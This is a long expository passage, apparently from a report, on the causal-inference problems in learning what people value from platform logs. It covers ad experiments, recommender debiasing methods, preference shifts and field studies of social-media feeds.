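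Developers can also train language models directly on the results of randomised tests. Loghmani cites Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra (2024) as an example of fine-tuning on A/B tests. Many companies already have archives of such tests. The tests must randomise who actually sees each version, and platforms' ad-testing tools usually don't do this.

Random exposure corrects the comparison between texts, but it doesn't make clicks a good goal. *From What Works to Why It Works*, the abstract of a talk at the business school CEIBS, reports that after standard fine-tuning on A/B tests, the share of a model's headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also used more exaggerated language and a narrower vocabulary. A "shocking" headline may indeed have got more clicks than its rival in the tests. But the tests presumably measured the word's effect while it was fairly rare,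 so they provide little evidence of how readers would respond if it appeared in almost half of all headlines.

### What outsiders would need to see

An outside researcher who wanted to apply these corrections would need more than a list of posts and their likes. For each exposure, the log would have to contain:

- the items the system could have shown, and the one it did show, with its position
- the probability of that choice, and the information about the user that it depended on
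- whether the choice was part of a random test, and which version of the algorithm made it
- the user's response, including no response

Public datasets often lack the probability that each item would be shown. Baidu's dataset, for example, doesn't include the scores its production system assigned to each result, which Hager and colleagues recommend that companies release. Similarly, reweighting the training pairs for AdLlama, the ad-writing model that Meta trained on clicks, would require knowing how likely Facebook was to show each text to each viewer. No one can supply these probabilities later if the platform didn't record them.

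Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who pass an official vetting process can now request internal data from very large platforms and search engines, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. "Very large" means more than 45 million users in the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the EU has designated about 25 services, most recently ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine.

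The process opened in October 2025. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*).

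The rules also limit what researchers can ask for. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that researchers can access data only as far as is necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks and the measures against them. These risks include harm to elections, minors and fundamental rights. A study of how a feed affects teenagers could qualify, but a project to learn what people value would probably have to be framed as a study of such a risk.

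The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough. It rarely would be for propensity weighting, because a public post may show how many people liked it but not who had the chance to. The form of the data could be a larger obstacle. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that the rules never define "data" and argues that platforms interpret the term narrowly to mean aggregated, predefined datasets. Aggregated data can't be reweighted, because the calculation needs a separate probability for each exposure.

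## What can be done when the chance of being shown is unknown?

Researchers who get access to a platform's internal data may still not find the propensities, because platforms often don't save enough information to calculate them. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, explain why this is so for online ads. Three things must happen before a person sees an ad, so the chance of exposure is a product:

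P(shown) = P(ad enters the auction) × P(it wins, if it enters) × P(it appears on screen, if it wins)

Suppose the sawmill's ad has a 50% chance of entering an auction for Ruth, a 20% chance of winning it, and a 60% chance of appearing on her screen if it wins. Multiplying these gives her a propensity of 6% for that auction. All three chances could be different an hour later, because the first depends on how fast the sawmill is spending its budget, the second on what other advertisers bid at that moment, and the third on how far Ruth scrolls.

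To reconstruct the 6% afterwards, Facebook would have to save the state of every auction. It probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, on systems that different teams manage. Companies may also limit how long they keep detailed records about individuals. The study lost data this way. Its early version covered 850 experiments, but when the researchers wanted to add a second method, Facebook no longer had the individual records for some of them, and the final version covers 563.

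Outsiders know even less, because they can't see the features the algorithm uses or when the company changed its model. The most common response is to adjust for whatever the log contains.

### Subtracting the influences you know about

Suppose holiday listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings. The word may attract guests, or hosts may use it mostly for cheap places, which get more bookings anyway. Loghmani, who uses this example, warns that a language model trained on such records might call a luxury riverside property affordable. His method, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the outcome is a sum:

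outcome = effect of the text and other features + effect of the confounders + noise

The developer estimates the confounders' effect, subtracts it from each recorded outcome, and trains the reward model on what remains. Estimating that effect is the hard part, because cheap and expensive listings also differ in their titles. Loghmani uses an instrumental variable, something that changes the confounder but has no other connection to the outcome. A tax cut that lowered the price of some listings might work, if it didn't also change who was travelling.

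He tested the method by training a small language model to write sports headlines, using an invented measure of success:

success = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise

Sentiment is how positive the headline is, and stands in for quality. Popularity is the confounder. In one version of the test, it depends only on which team the headline mentions, with East Coast teams the most popular, plus some noise. In the other, it also falls by 10.5 times the sentiment, as if bad news drew bigger crowds. Substituting this into the formula, with "team" for the team's popularity, gives:

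success = sentiment + 0.1 × (team − 10.5 × sentiment) + noise = 0.1 × team − 0.05 × sentiment + noise

Positive headlines therefore appear to do slightly worse, although their real effect is strongly positive. The table shows the average sentiment of 3,000 new headlines after training, with the number that mention East Coast teams in brackets:

| What the reward model learned from | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity falls with sentiment |
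|---|---|---|
| Recorded success | 0.727 (1,190) | 0.493 (1,119) |
| Recorded success, with popularity as an extra input | 0.822 (499) | 0.521 (808) |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 (531) | 0.850 (490) |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 (466) | 0.881 (466) |

In the harder version, only DeconfoundLM came close to the model trained on true sentiment. Giving the reward model each story's popularity as an extra input didn't help much, probably because popularity and sentiment were too closely linked for the reward model to separate their effects.

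The correction doesn't have to be exact. If Loghmani had estimated popularity's effect at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the remaining signal would have been 0.475 × sentiment + 0.05 × team, which still rewards positive headlines. But the simulation follows the formula the method assumes, with one known confounder whose effect is simply added. Loghmani doesn't say what he used as the instrument, and a good instrument may not exist on a real platform.

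It can also be unclear what to subtract. Upworthy's click-through rates varied from month to month, and Loghmani points out that changes in editorial staff may be part of the reason. If better editors arrived in March, subtracting March's higher click rate would remove some of the quality that the model should learn. Researchers also can't subtract an influence that wasn't recorded, such as the mix of people who saw each text in AdLlama's training data.

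### Fifteen experiments with a known answer

Randomised experiments can test whether adjusting for recorded variables works, because they give the answer the adjustment should reach. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 large Facebook ad campaigns from 2015. Each was a Lift test, with a control group that couldn't see the ads. The researchers measured each campaign's effect from the experiment, then discarded the control group and tried to get the same answer by comparing people who had seen the ads with eligible people who hadn't.

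People who see an ad differ from people who miss it. Someone on holiday may neither open Facebook nor shop online, so the people who miss an ad would have bought less anyway. Facebook also favours people it expects to respond, and other advertisers' bids affect who sees the ad. But some exposure is close to random. Missing a train may lead someone to check Facebook at an unusual time, and a yogurt company's bids may be unrelated to who wants a luxury car. An adjustment could succeed if it removed the systematic differences and kept the random ones.

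One of the campaigns, for a retailer, covered 25.5 million people. Its ads increased purchases by 73% among those who saw them, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 103%. These are the increases that the researchers estimated without the control group, adding more information at each step:

| Information used | Matching | Grouping plus regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 316% | 316% |
| Facebook profile and usage | 145% | 98% |
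| Plus census data for the user's area | 131% | 87% |
| Plus recent activity on Facebook | 143% | 96% |
| Plus Facebook's match score | 95% | 74% |

The matching method pairs each person who saw the ads with someone who didn't but had a similar estimated propensity. The other method groups people by estimated propensity, then uses regression to adjust for the remaining differences within each group. The match score summarises thousands of behavioural variables that Facebook uses to find people who resemble an advertiser's desired customers.

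Adding census and activity data made little difference, while the match score, which comes from Facebook's own targeting tools, helped a lot. The final figure of 74% is almost exactly right. But five methods using the same information gave answers from 37% to 100%, and an advertiser without the experiment couldn't have known which to believe.

The adjusted estimates were much less accurate for other campaigns. In one, the experiment found an increase of 2.4%, while the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the eligible people had seen those ads, so Facebook could be very selective in picking likely buyers. In another, the experiment also found an increase of 2.4%, but many of the adjusted estimates were around −10%, which would mean the ads had put people off. The estimates were usually too high, and in half of the campaigns every method was wrong by a factor of three.

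Analysts often check an adjustment by comparing the two groups on every recorded variable, but this check did not reveal the errors either. Gordon and colleagues achieved good balance on age, location, activity and the other recorded variables in all 15 campaigns, even when the estimate was very wrong.

The researchers also calculated how much information was missing. They simulated a hidden variable strong enough to correct each estimate, then compared its explanatory power with that of the recorded variables. For some campaigns, the hidden variable would have needed more explanatory power than all the recorded ones combined.

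### Five thousand variables

The later study, *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. It covers 1,673 outcomes across 663 pairs of test and control groups, from 563 experiments that started between November 2019 and March 2020. The typical pair contained over seven million people. The researchers chose the experiments at random from large ones in the United States, so the results are more representative than those from the 15 hand-picked campaigns, but they represent only advertisers who run experiments.

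They also had more than 5,000 variables for each person, including interests, past purchases and Facebook's estimated action rate, the prediction it uses in the auction. Neural networks used these variables to estimate each person's propensity. One method divided people into 100 bands by propensity and compared those who saw the ad with those who didn't within each band. The other, double machine learning, added a second neural network to predict outcomes, and combined the two predictions much as the doubly robust estimate in the previous section does. These are the median increases:

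| Outcome | Experiment | Propensity bands | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Double machine learning came closer, but its estimate still differed significantly from the experiment's in about 75% of cases. The errors varied too much for an advertiser to correct them by dividing every estimate by three or four. For example, in one tenth of the results for middle steps, the experiments found a typical increase of 56%, while the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ran from about −100% to 160%.

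The adjustments helped, but average errors remained large even in favourable conditions. Double machine learning was more accurate than the unadjusted comparison about four times in five, and in more than half of cases it removed at least half of the unadjusted comparison's error. Both methods were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

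Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the methods. They recorded most of the personal variables on the Sunday before each campaign, and the estimated action rate when the auction first considered the person. Facebook kept updating its predictions after that, and competing bids changed from one auction to the next. So the researchers had thousands of facts about each person but lacked the live information that determined whether the person saw the ad. Even a large number of variables can't guarantee a correct answer if the algorithm used other variables to choose who saw the ad.

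Moakler works at Meta, which has an interest in persuading advertisers to use its experiments. But the results are not especially flattering to the company, since the experiments showed that its ads were much less effective than the simpler comparisons suggested.

The 2025 study of Meta's A/B tests by Burtch and colleagues, including Gordon and Moakler, supports this explanation. The audiences differed more in Meta's internal summary of each user than in ordinary characteristics.

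There is also evidence that better records could solve the problem. *Close Enough?* describes a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built his own system for bidding on ads and so had the details of each auction. His estimate, which used those details instead of a control group, matched the result of an experiment. Zielnicki and colleagues' Netflix model also did well when compared with an experiment. It drew on the recommender's own data, though some random recommendations helped too.

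The Facebook studies measured how ads affect purchases, while a learner usually has to predict how people would respond to things they haven't seen. Both tasks require the recorded variables to capture whatever made some people more likely both to see an item and to respond to it. The learner's errors may be smaller, though, because differences in taste between people can be large, while ads have such small effects on purchases that a slight difference between the people who saw an ad and those who didn't can overwhelm them.

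### Working backwards from what people saw

If the important variables are missing, researchers may be able to infer them. Suppose people who watch one western usually watch others, and rarely watch foreign dramas. Something must link those choices, such as taste, location or a category in the recommender. *The Deconfounded Recommender* describes a way to estimate this hidden cause without knowing what it is.

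The method first looks only at who rated which films, ignoring the ratings themselves. It gives each person and each film a few hidden factors, and uses them to predict how likely each person was to come across each film. It then adds this prediction to an ordinary model of ratings:

rating = match between person and film + γ × predicted exposure + noise

The number γ (gamma) differs from person to person and measures how strongly predicted exposure is related to their ratings. Suppose a woman has watched dozens of westerns and two Korean dramas, and liked them all. An ordinary recommender would infer that she mainly likes westerns. The new method also accounts for how unlikely she was to come across the dramas, so it gives more weight to her enjoyment of them.

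The paper proves that the method gives unbiased answers under three main conditions. No confounder may affect exposure to only one item, the number of items must grow without limit, and exposures must follow the assumed model. The first condition could fail for the teenager whose feed was full of football. If the platform shows a string quartet only to people who have searched for violin lessons, and the search affects nothing else they see, the rest of their viewing history contains no trace of the search.

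The underlying theory, which Yixin Wang and David Blei published in 2018 as *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, started a dispute among statisticians. In 2019 Alexander D'Amour gave examples in which different causal effects fit the same data equally well, even with many causes to learn from. Elizabeth Ogburn, Ilya Shpitser and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen went further and rejected the theory's premise. They argued that a variable that explains why people see certain items together need not account for every hidden cause of both exposure and response, and that no pattern in the data can show that it does.

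Suppose half of a platform's users watched a film and gave it four stars on average. The other half might also have given it four stars, or only two. The log would be the same in either case, so a model of who watched what would fit it equally well. An analyst can check how well the model predicts exposure, but not whether it accounts for what affects both exposure and ratings.

Wang and Blei replied that their premise was correct and that the critics hadn't backed up their claim of basic errors. *The Deconfounded Recommender* also replies briefly to D'Amour that it studies the effect of one item at a time and that his examples rest on different assumptions. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but an analyst who uses the method on a real platform still has to assume that the conditions hold. The critics are right that the analyst can't confirm this from the log.

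The paper tests the method on the song and coat datasets from the previous section, which also include people's ratings of randomly chosen items. With a standard rating model, the average squared error fell from 1.963 to 1.768 for songs and from 1.422 to 1.341 for coats. Across three rating models and both datasets, the method reduced the error in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other.

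It also usually did better than propensity weighting, but the weighting was a weak version that used a fixed formula, in which a three-star rating was a quarter as likely to appear as a four-star one. When Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities from a small random sample of ratings, the error for songs was 0.989. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a few thousand random ratings seem to have helped more than inferring the hidden cause.

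These tests also don't show how the method would handle a delivery algorithm, because people had chosen the songs and coats themselves. The method treats an item as seen only if the person rated it, so on a feed it would count a post as unseen if someone scrolled past it without rating it.

### Planning for the worst

Suppose 2% of a shop's users click on a kettle. The shop may have shown the kettle to 4% of its users, half of whom clicked, or to 40%, one in twenty of whom clicked. Many datasets record only clicks, so they can't show which happened. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System*, Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020) address this problem by training a recommender to do well even if the pattern of exposure is unfavourable.

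They train two models against each other. One predicts what users want. The other invents a propensity for each user and item, trying to give the most weight to the first model's worst mistakes. The first model tries to minimise this quantity, and the second tries to maximise it:

average of (first model's error / invented propensity) − α × second model's own error

The second part keeps the invented propensities from becoming implausible by requiring the second model to also predict people's responses reasonably well. This requirement makes sense because an earlier recommender probably chose what people saw. A larger α makes it stricter.

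In a simulation based on book ratings from Goodreads, the researchers knew the true exposures. They measured how often the item a user chose next was among the model's top ten recommendations. The adversarial method raised this rate from 31.8% to 33.5%, close to the 33.8% that the same model achieved with the true propensities. With MovieLens ratings, the rate rose from 39.4% to 40.3%.

The researchers, who worked for Walmart, also tested whether the invented propensities could help offline tests predict live results more accurately. In eight live experiments on the company's website, the average squared error of these predictions was 0.18 with ordinary offline testing, 0.14 with a simple correction for each item's popularity, and 0.12 with the invented propensities. Eight experiments are too few to show that the invented propensities work better than the simpler correction.

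"Worst case" here means the worst case that the penalty allows. If α is too large, the method may not consider the true pattern of exposure. If α is too small, the recommender is trained for patterns that no real platform would produce. We can't tell from the log which α is right. Xu and colleagues also found that training the second model could go badly with poor settings. Their mathematical results assume that every propensity is above some minimum, so they don't cover items that a person had no chance of seeing.

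A more modest approach is to report a range, as with the bicycle video when some users had no chance of seeing it. Suppose 1,000 women live in the sawmill's town and Meta shows the job ad to 100 of them, 30 of whom click. The click rate for all the women could be anything from 3% to 93%, depending on how many of the other 900 would have clicked.

Assumptions can narrow this range. If the women who didn't see the ad were no more likely to click than those who did, the rate is at most 30%. If they were at least a tenth as likely, it is at least 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 3%, or 5.7%. A range of 5.7% to 30% is much more useful than 3% to 93%, but it could be wrong. If Meta had found every woman in town who was interested, the true rate would be 3%, which is outside this range.

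### Waiting for an accident

Sometimes an event outside the platform's control changes what people see, creating a natural experiment like the jumps in Amazon traffic that Sharma and colleagues used. Suppose a feed's ranking system fails for two hours one morning, and everyone sees the newest posts first. The teenager might then see a string quartet. The responses would be good evidence about people who were online that morning and posts from the previous few hours, but not necessarily about other people or posts.

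*Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) gives several examples from advertising. In one, more people watch the Super Bowl in a city whose team is doing well, but companies plan their ads many months earlier, before anyone knows which teams will do well. Researchers can therefore estimate the ads' effect by comparing later sales across cities. This estimate applies to the extra viewers who watched because their team did well, and they may respond differently from people who watch every year.

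The same paper describes research at a casino that had chosen who received promotions based on how people gambled. The researchers knew the casino's rule, so they could correct for it. They used their estimates to design a new way of targeting promotions, which earned more profit than the alternatives in a field experiment. This worked because they knew the rule, but the rule a modern delivery algorithm follows is rarely known.

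A change in the price of showing an ad can also help. Suppose the clothing shop that usually outbids the sawmill for Ruth runs out of stock and stops advertising for a week. Ruth and other women now see the job ad for a reason unrelated to their interest in the work. We can learn from their responses about women the sawmill had been losing to the shop's higher bids, but not about women Meta had always considered unlikely to click. Comparing that week with others would be misleading if the shop had stopped advertising because a local factory closed, since more women would be looking for work.

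Changes in a platform's rules have similar limits. When Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System for housing ads, some people began to see ads they would previously have missed. An analyst could study how these people responded, but they are only the people for whom a changed bid was enough to win the auction. A simple comparison of the months before and after would also reflect any change in the housing market.

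In ad auctions, some ads barely win and others barely lose, so which of them get shown is partly accidental. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* describes a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam that used these near-ties to measure how an ad's position on a search page affects its results. Gordon and colleagues discuss a similar approach for ads on social media, but point out that it would require the platform to share its full data and rules. They argue that a platform capable of that could probably run a randomised experiment instead.

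Near-ties also provide evidence about only a narrow group of people. In the original sawmill example, the ad needed a total value above 0.018 to win. With a bid of $2 and a quality score of 0.002, it would tie at a predicted click rate of 0.8%. Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses would show how the ad affected job applications from people near that rate. Dan's predicted rate was 1% and Ruth's was 0.6%, so the comparison wouldn't include either of them.

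## Without the platform's selection, would behaviour show what people value?

If the corrections in the last two sections worked perfectly, a platform would know how every user would respond to every item. Selection would no longer distort its data, but a developer could still be wrong to treat the responses as a record of what people value. Earlier exposure may have shaped the responses, in which case there is no unaffected preference to recover. People also click on, watch and buy things they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

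### Ratings that follow the prediction

People usually rate a film or song after experiencing it, so the rating should depend only on how much they liked it. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review their own experiments on whether it does. They raised or lowered a recommender's predicted rating, showed it to people, and then asked them for their own rating.

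On a five-star scale, moving the predicted rating shown to people by one star moved their own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes. It happened even when people rated the item straight afterwards, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation. When people could name their own price for songs, from 0 to 99 cents, each extra star in the prediction also raised their offers by almost 20%, even if they had to listen to a sample first.

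Suppose a man would give a comedy three stars if the recommender displayed a predicted rating of three, but about 3.35 if it wrongly displayed four. In the second case, the log shows an error of 0.65 stars instead of a full star, so the recommender looks more accurate than it is, and the inflated rating goes into its next round of training. Random exposure wouldn't prevent this, because it changes which items people see but not whether predicted ratings appear beside them.

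A platform could reduce the problem by hiding its predicted ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues tried seven ways of displaying them, and all of them still shifted people's own ratings, though graphs did so less than numbers. Lists of recommended items without predicted ratings had no detectable effect on later ratings. The platform would also have to hide other users' average ratings, which shifted people's own ratings by a similar amount.

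The experiments don't show whether people who saw a high prediction enjoyed the song more or only reported that they did. If they enjoyed it more, the rating is accurate and the recommender has changed the experience; otherwise, the rating is wrong. Researchers also know little about how long the effect lasts.

### Choosing a baseline for changes in taste

A recommender can also change what people want to see next, as the one in the first section did when it turned someone with no interest in chess into a club player. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, are especially concerned about systems that maximise engagement over long periods. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the platform has more content for them, so such a system can increase engagement by moving people toward those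 tastes. The researchers propose estimating these changes before a company deploys a new recommender, and training it to avoid the ones that look risky.

The researchers represent a person's tastes at a given time as a list of numbers, and each item as a list of the same length. To get the item's value to the person, they multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Nobody can observe the tastes directly, so the researchers train a neural network on the items that earlier recommenders showed and the choices people made from them. The network estimates the person's current tastes, and an assumed formula converts those into the probability of each choice. The researchers can then simulate a new recommender. It offers a set of items, the simulated user picks one, the network updates the tastes, and the cycle repeats.

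Judging whether a change is undesirable requires something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues suggest two baselines, which they call "safe shifts". One is the tastes the person had at the start, and the other is the tastes the person would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. The training objective adds both to ordinary engagement:

value under current tastes + ν₁ × value under initial tastes + ν₂ × value under random-feed tastes

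All three terms score the same chosen items, and ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) set how much each baseline counts. Chess videos would score highly under the club player's current tastes but poorly under their initial tastes.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave a recommender a reason to push people toward those tastes. These are the average totals for three recommenders:

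| Value measured by | Trained for immediate engagement | Trained for long-term engagement | Long-term, with safe-shift terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement delivered the most value as judged by users' current tastes, but only because it had changed those tastes. The same items would have had slightly negative value under the tastes those users started with. Adding the safe-shift terms reduced the value under current tastes by about 30% and greatly increased the value under both baselines.

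A real company wouldn't know its users' true tastes, so the researchers repeated the test using only the estimated model. The safe-shift terms still helped, but the model underestimated the damage that the ordinary recommender did, putting its total across the three measures at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

The designer has to choose the baselines and their weights, and neither baseline is neutral. A person's initial tastes depend on what they saw before anyone started measuring, and treating those tastes as safe means counting the chess player's new enthusiasm as damage. A random feed depends on the catalogue, so if most of a platform's videos are about football, the feed will mostly show football. Carroll and colleagues describe the ideal baseline as the way a person's tastes would develop if they could take in all the content and fully controlled their own development. They offer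 the random feed as an approximation, and accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

Users could choose the baseline instead, but their answers might depend on when the platform asked. Before seeing the chess clips, the club player might have said that evenings of chess were a waste of time, but by spring might be grateful for them. More data on how tastes change wouldn't settle which judgement should count.

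### Tastes people haven't discovered

Exposure matters even if tastes never change, because people often have to try things to find out whether they like them. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a person whose tastes are fixed but unknown to that person. Each experience combines several features:

enjoyment = known baseline + Σ (amount of feature × taste for that feature) + noise

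The person knows how much they enjoyed each experience, but has to work out which features were responsible. In the model, they do this by fitting a linear regression to all their experiences so far. How much they learn depends on which features appeared together.

For example, suppose a woman watches 20 videos and wants to know whether she likes history and whether she likes jokes. If ten videos contain only history and ten contain only jokes, the variance of each estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.10 times the variance of the noise. If 18 videos contain both, one contains only history and one contains only jokes, she sees each feature 19 times instead of ten, but the variance rises to 0.51 times the noise variance because she can't tell which feature she enjoyed in the videos with both. Another video with both would leave it at 0.51, while a history video without jokes would reduce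 the variance for history to 0.34.

Della Lena and colleagues prove a general version of this. A provider that doesn't know the person's tastes can slow learning most by continuing to offer the combinations that already dominate the person's experience, and speed it up most by breaking those combinations apart. A provider that knows the person's mistakes can stop the person from learning altogether. If the woman overrates history by as much as she underrates jokes, an equal mix of the two will be about as enjoyable as she expects, so nothing will prompt her to revise either belief.

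A survey wouldn't reveal this woman's tastes, because she doesn't know them herself. A randomised test wouldn't fully reveal them either, because her clicks would depend on beliefs she formed from her earlier feed. Random exposure over a long period would help her learn what she likes, but her first responses would still reflect those beliefs.

The model assumes that people remember every experience and analyse it like statisticians, which real people don't. It also treats tastes as fixed, while Carroll and colleagues let them change. A log may not show which assumption is right, because someone who comes to like chess over several months could be acquiring a taste or discovering one they always had.

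### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments suggest that changing people's feeds for a few weeks or months has modest effects on them. Most of these experiments have measured political attitudes, which are closer to values than tastes in videos are. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues of the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram. Between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, the study found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political side than toward the other.

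Participants in such earlier experiments had already used algorithmic feeds, so the experiments couldn't show whether the feeds had already shaped their views, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching an algorithm off and switching it on in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks.

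Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these accounts after it was switched off. This likely explains the difference. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so part of the algorithm's influence remained. People had also chosen their own settings before the study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Either way, switching off an algorithm doesn't restore the views someone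 would have had without it.

The experiment had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more quickly than deeper political identities. If so, a learner should infer someone's values more cautiously from their views on current issues than from their long-held commitments.

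Other experiments have changed which posts people see without turning the algorithm off. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts came to feel about two points colder toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer came to feel about two points warmer.

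In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months. The new rankings reduced polarisation without reducing engagement, according to the project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. However, the sample was selective, because only 55% of the 17,095 people who installed the necessary browser extension kept it for a week.

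*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes three experiments on YouTube that compared slanted recommendations with balanced ones on gun policy and the minimum wage. It reports little change in attitudes.

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that a few weeks of a different feed will transform most people's political convictions. They don't rule out larger changes over years, or in a small minority of users. They also don't measure how a feed changes people's tastes in music, films or hobbies, which may be easier to influence.

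### Longer sessions can be worth less

People may not endorse what they do even when the platform has not influenced it. The man in the first section watched a motorway pile-up late at night, although he wants to be asleep by eleven. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this kind of behaviour to finishing a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who refills the empty bowl may make things worse, although guests might welcome more salad.

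Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a considered side. While the considered side is interested, it gets an average value v̄ from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that it stays interested. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user may not stop. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the averages are:

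items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the considered side is interested, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps the user there. With v̄ = 2 and W = 1, a platform could double its average session in two very different ways:

| Content | Items watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
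| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 5/6) | 10 | 0 |

A perfectly randomised test would measure the longer sessions accurately in both cases. The platform still couldn't tell from the test whether users had gained or lost five points of value, because the average session length is the same either way. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed.

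In the last row of the table, a visit is worth nothing to the considered side. If the content became even slightly more moreish, that side would stop opening the app, and the average session would fall from ten items to zero. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. The considered side decides whether to visit, so return visits contain information that session length doesn't, but they show only that a visit is worth something, not how much.

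Content that appeals to impulse isn't always bad for the user. In another version of the model, more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so making items more moreish benefits users until the extra time they spend outweighs the extra enjoyment. The model also treats the considered side's preferences as the user's real preferences, which is a moral judgement. Someone who plans to study all weekend but spends an afternoon laughing at comedy clips may later decide that the plan was the mistake.

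In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that some such judgement is unavoidable. The man might value crash videos and be acting sensibly, or he might value sleep and be acting on impulse. Both explanations predict the same click, so no amount of behavioural data can show which is right. A developer has to add what Gorman and Armstrong call a normative assumption, for example that his view on Sunday morning counts for more than his behaviour on Saturday night.

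The researchers illustrate the problem with simulated users and a recommender that has each user's exact probability of finishing each video, so missing responses are not an issue. When it picked the video the user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77% of its choices, but each choice left them about 2.4 points worse off on average than doing something else. When a recommender picked the video that best matched their preferences, users finished only about 46% but gained about 3 points. The size of this gap depends on the researchers' assumptions, including that tricks such as cliffhangers hold people's attention without giving them anything of value.

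### What people on X said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured the gap on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Because they judged every tweet, the results included their opinions of tweets the ranking would have left out.

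The table shows how the engagement-based selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

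Twitter's own randomised tests had found that engagement-based ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. People were less likely to say they wanted the political tweets it showed them than the newest political tweets. For tweets overall, they were slightly more likely to say they wanted the ranked ones, so engagement does contain some information about what people want.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and some may have tired of answering questions about 20 tweets. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues also shows that the algorithm influences which accounts people follow, so even the recent tweets used for comparison were partly shaped by it.

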